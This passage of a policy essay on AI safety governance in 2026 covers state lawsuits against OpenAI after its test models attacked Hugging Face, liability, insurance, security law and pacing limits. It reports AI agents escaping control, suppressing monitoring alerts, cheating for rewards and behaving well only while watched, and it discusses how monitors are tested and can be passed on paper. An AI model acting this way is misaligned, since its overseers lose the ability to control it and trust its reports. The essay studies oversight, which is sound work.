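One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models for internal use. This would stop customers from misusing them, but a thief could still steal the weights, and a misaligned model would have access to the company's systems. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". So employees who win a promise not to release a model should also ask what the company will use it for.

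OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. Six days later, Anthropic announced its six-week delay. If the spokesperson meant the same delay, the article did not cause it, though the arguments among employees may have.

### Suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack

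California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

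The suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investors about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 to the public. If a court counted 80 violations by each entity, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation by each entity for each of ten million misled customers, the penalty would be $50 billion. California courts have some freedom in how they count violations, so the company can't easily predict what it might owe.

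Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices. A court order could do more for safety than the fines, because a judge can punish a company for disobeying it and can appoint someone to check that the company complies. But the judge would have to decide which safeguards are good enough, and the case could take years, by which time OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved several times.

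OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. A spokesperson quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also pointed to the detailed reports the company has published since the attack. The complaint about being singled out is reasonable, but it is a weak defence of OpenAI's safeguards, because a company is still responsible for a problem that its rivals share.

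Bonta's use of OpenAI's own reports is more troubling. He cites the company's disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A rival's lawyers could conclude that it is safer not to look for such problems, or not to write them down. Courts and legislators could reduce this incentive by lowering penalties for companies that promptly disclose problems and raising them for companies that conceal them.

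Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, mainly over how ChatGPT treats its users. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding serious risks. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Suing Altman personally could influence him more than a suit that left only the company to pay. But the obvious response to this suit is to protect young users better, which would not secure model weights.

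### Paying before the accident

To make developers spend money before a disaster, a court would have to charge them for harm that could have happened. Suppose an escaped model does $2 million of damage, but there was a one in 1,000 chance that it would do $100 billion. On average, taking that risk would cause about $100 million of harm, 50 times the actual damage. Weil wants punitive damages to cover this gap. However, the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for actual harm. A court that followed this guidance would add less than $20 million. Legislators could allow larger awards, but until they do, developers will pay little for near misses.

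An insurer can charge in advance, inspect the company, and refuse to cover it if it lacks a safeguard. But the policies are small compared with the cost of the most expensive safeguards. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. If there were a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, a fair premium would be about $3 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would justify a discount of only about $1.5 million. That might pay for a better procedure for approving access to the weights, but it would cover almost none of a $10 billion security programme. Insurers could therefore have more influence through inspections than through discounts.

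A shared fund for accident damages would give AI developers a reason to watch each other. If damages from a nuclear accident in the United States exceed the plant's own insurance, federal law makes the owners of every reactor contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. If five AI developers each had to contribute up to $20 billion after an accident at any of them, the fund would provide up to $100 billion, which is still far too little for a $5 trillion disaster. But each developer could lose $20 billion through a rival's carelessness, so it would have good reason to pay for inspections and insist that the others accept them. Developers are unlikely to volunteer for this, so a government would have to require it.

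### What the law requires on security

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The plan must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights, but the law sets no minimum standard for that protection. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects employees who work on serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities.

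SB 53 also requires companies to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, but a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A company that discovered that a foreign state had copied its best model might not have to report the theft under that part of the law.

The European Union's code of practice is more demanding. A developer that signs it must state which attackers its security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outside groups. This minimum is close to RAND's SL3. The developer must also report a serious security breach, including a theft of weights, within five days. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding, and a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is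 higher.

For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion. If the developer could save $1 billion by ignoring a security requirement, a two-thirds chance of that fine would cancel the saving. Under SB 53, California would have to prove 1,000 violations to have the same effect. Even the European fine can only make a company meet the code's standard, which does not require protection against the most capable states.

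OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is an example of compliance. The company encrypts its weights, requires more than one person to approve access, logs that access and hires outsiders to test its defences. These measures are sensible and auditors can check most of them, but the framework does not specify how capable a thief they should stop. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI does everything in the framework without learning whether a state could steal the weights.

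### Industry objections

In 2024, companies fought hard against SB 1047, a stronger California bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill could drive companies out of the state. Others feared it would hurt small companies and developers that publish their models' weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires far fewer safeguards than SB 1047 would have, though it makes companies publish much more.

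The complaint about conflicting rules looks weaker now that OpenAI has a single framework designed to satisfy both California and the EU. Publishing such plans in several places can't be a great burden if one document can be reused. Conflicting technical requirements would be a bigger problem, because rebuilding a data centre is harder than reusing a document. Small companies are exempt from SB 53's strictest duties, which apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

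Another objection is that safety rules help China by slowing American companies. This has some force against a long delay that applies only to American companies, but much less against security rules, because Chinese theft of American model weights would close the gap faster than almost any regulation. Companies that make this argument therefore have more reason than most to support SL4.

### Government control over releases

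The US government can keep a product off the market, which is a stronger tool than a fine. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how it began to do this. In June 2026, an executive order called for voluntary government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

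These controls are easy to enforce, since anyone can see whether a model is on sale. But they come too late for some of the worst dangers. The models that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test inside OpenAI, and a thief can steal a model before it goes on sale. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the government is asking for better safeguards or only for an early look at the models.

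AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require American companies to slow down, and that this would take little time to set up. Its simplest proposal is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. Inspectors would need access to the companies to enforce the ban. Amodei's proposals for a law include such inspectors, who would be independent evaluators working inside each developer. He writes that a White House accord has recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

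Karpf objects to letting the companies design these rules, and sees regulation as the way to change what is profitable for them. The companies know the most about their own models, so legislators will need their evidence. But a company with a good monitoring system and weak physical security has reason to recommend a law about monitoring, so officials should ask outside specialists what its recommendation leaves out.

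### Limits that rivals would share

Rivals can promise a company that it won't fall behind them if it slows down, which no employee or court can do. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research across the industry. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but they signed as individuals, and the letter commits no company to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing such arrangements before the government gets involved.

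Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that when one developer finds a sufficiently dangerous ability in a model, all developers should pause work on similar models until they have suitable safeguards. However, rivals that agree to hold back products may be breaking competition law. One solution in the paper is for each company to sign its own contract to pause if any model fails a shared auditor's tests. The auditor would tell the other companies when that happens. A company that broke its contract could face legal action, which makes this kind of promise harder to abandon than a policy the company can rewrite.

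In OpenAI's proposal of November 30, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The proposal would set these limits before anyone finds a dangerous ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

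The limits need a measure that all developers can use. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the *loss*.

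Loss is harder to get around than a limit on computing power. A company that makes its training twice as efficient can build a better model with the same number of chips, but the improvement will appear in the model's loss. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Publishing the figures was a small but real sacrifice, and it got a response within days.

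On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he is keen to work on shared measures but sees serious drawbacks in using loss. It leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later. He also thinks a limit based on loss would be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

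If two companies stop at the same loss and one then does ten times as much reinforcement learning, both have kept to the limit. But the company that did more may have a model that is much more capable and also less trustworthy, since reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat for rewards. A limit on loss alone could therefore make the industry's models more dangerous at a given level of ability. Developers would also need to limit reinforcement learning or test the finished models.

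Even if the companies agreed on a measure, they would still have to agree on the limits. OpenAI had already argued in *AI progress and recommendations* that developers should adopt shared safety principles. In October 2026, when Altman was presenting several proposals to employees, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon find out how hard it is to get every developer to agree.

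The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which ten companies and six countries signed on November 9, shows how much an agreement can be weakened before it is signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google and Meta did not, although senior people from both had signed the July letter. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the agreement promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The warnings could be useful, because a developer that learns how a rival's model escaped can fix the same weakness. But the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and nothing in it would make a company hold back a model it wanted to release.

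### Buying what satisfies the outsider

Shlegeris warns that a company under pressure from people with other beliefs will try to satisfy those people, which may do little to reduce the risk. Suppose the developer that could spend 3 units on measures A and B, leaving 42% of the original risk, faces a regulator who will be satisfied with a safety report that costs 1 unit and cuts the risk by 2%. If the regulator is the only reason the company spends anything, it will produce the report and leave 98% of the risk. A bigger fine would make it more likely to produce the report, but would not make it buy A or B.

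A law could avoid this by limiting the total risk a company may create and letting the company choose how to stay within the limit. Shlegeris doubts this would work for AI takeover. He expects the real risks to be so high that a regulator who believed in them would take far more drastic action, so he would distrust any assessment that put the risk below the limit.

The events of 2026 partly support his warning. Government control over releases did not cover the internal tests in which models escaped. SB 53 requires a company to describe its security, but a company can describe it well and still be vulnerable to theft by a state. A limit on loss might lead companies to shift effort to a riskier kind of training.

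After the Hugging Face attack, however, officials, customers and safety researchers all wanted OpenAI to stop its models from breaking out, and the company spent money on isolated training computers and wider monitoring, which reduce that risk. Pressure seems to work well when outsiders have seen the danger. It works less well against an undetected theft or a model that behaves well only while people are watching, because the company can satisfy outsiders without solving the problem.

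Researchers can improve the result by asking for useful things that outsiders can check. The requests below are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to verify.

| Request | How an outsider could check it | How a company could comply without much benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | See whether the model is on sale | Use the model internally |
| Publish a safety plan | Read it | Promise very little |
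| Keep training computers off the internet | Inspect the connections and try to get out | Reconnect them after the inspection |
| Monitor all internal use by AI agents | Compare the monitoring records with the records of computer use | Use a monitor that misses most misbehaviour |
| Give safety research a fixed share of compute | Inspect the projects and their computer use | Relabel product work as safety |
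| Protect weights against strong states | Hire skilled attackers to test the defences | Limit the test to the best-protected systems |
| Show that a model is not misaligned | No reliable method yet | Train it to pass the test |

The first two are easy to check but allow a company to do very little. Isolated training computers and complete monitoring are better requests, because an inspector can test whether they work. For example, the inspector could secretly add 30 staged cases of misbehaviour to the records a monitor reads. If the monitor normally misses one such case in ten, it has about a 4% chance of catching all 30. Shlegeris favours control measures partly because outsiders can test them more reliably than they can test whether a model is aligned. The staged cases would have to resemble what a capable model might do, or a company could pass with a monitor that recognises only crude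 attempts.

Simple questions also make it easier to protect trade secrets. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment of its research was both ambiguous and useful to rivals. An assessor who checks whether a training cluster can reach the internet has less to withhold, because the answer is yes or no and a rival would learn almost nothing from it about how to build a better model.
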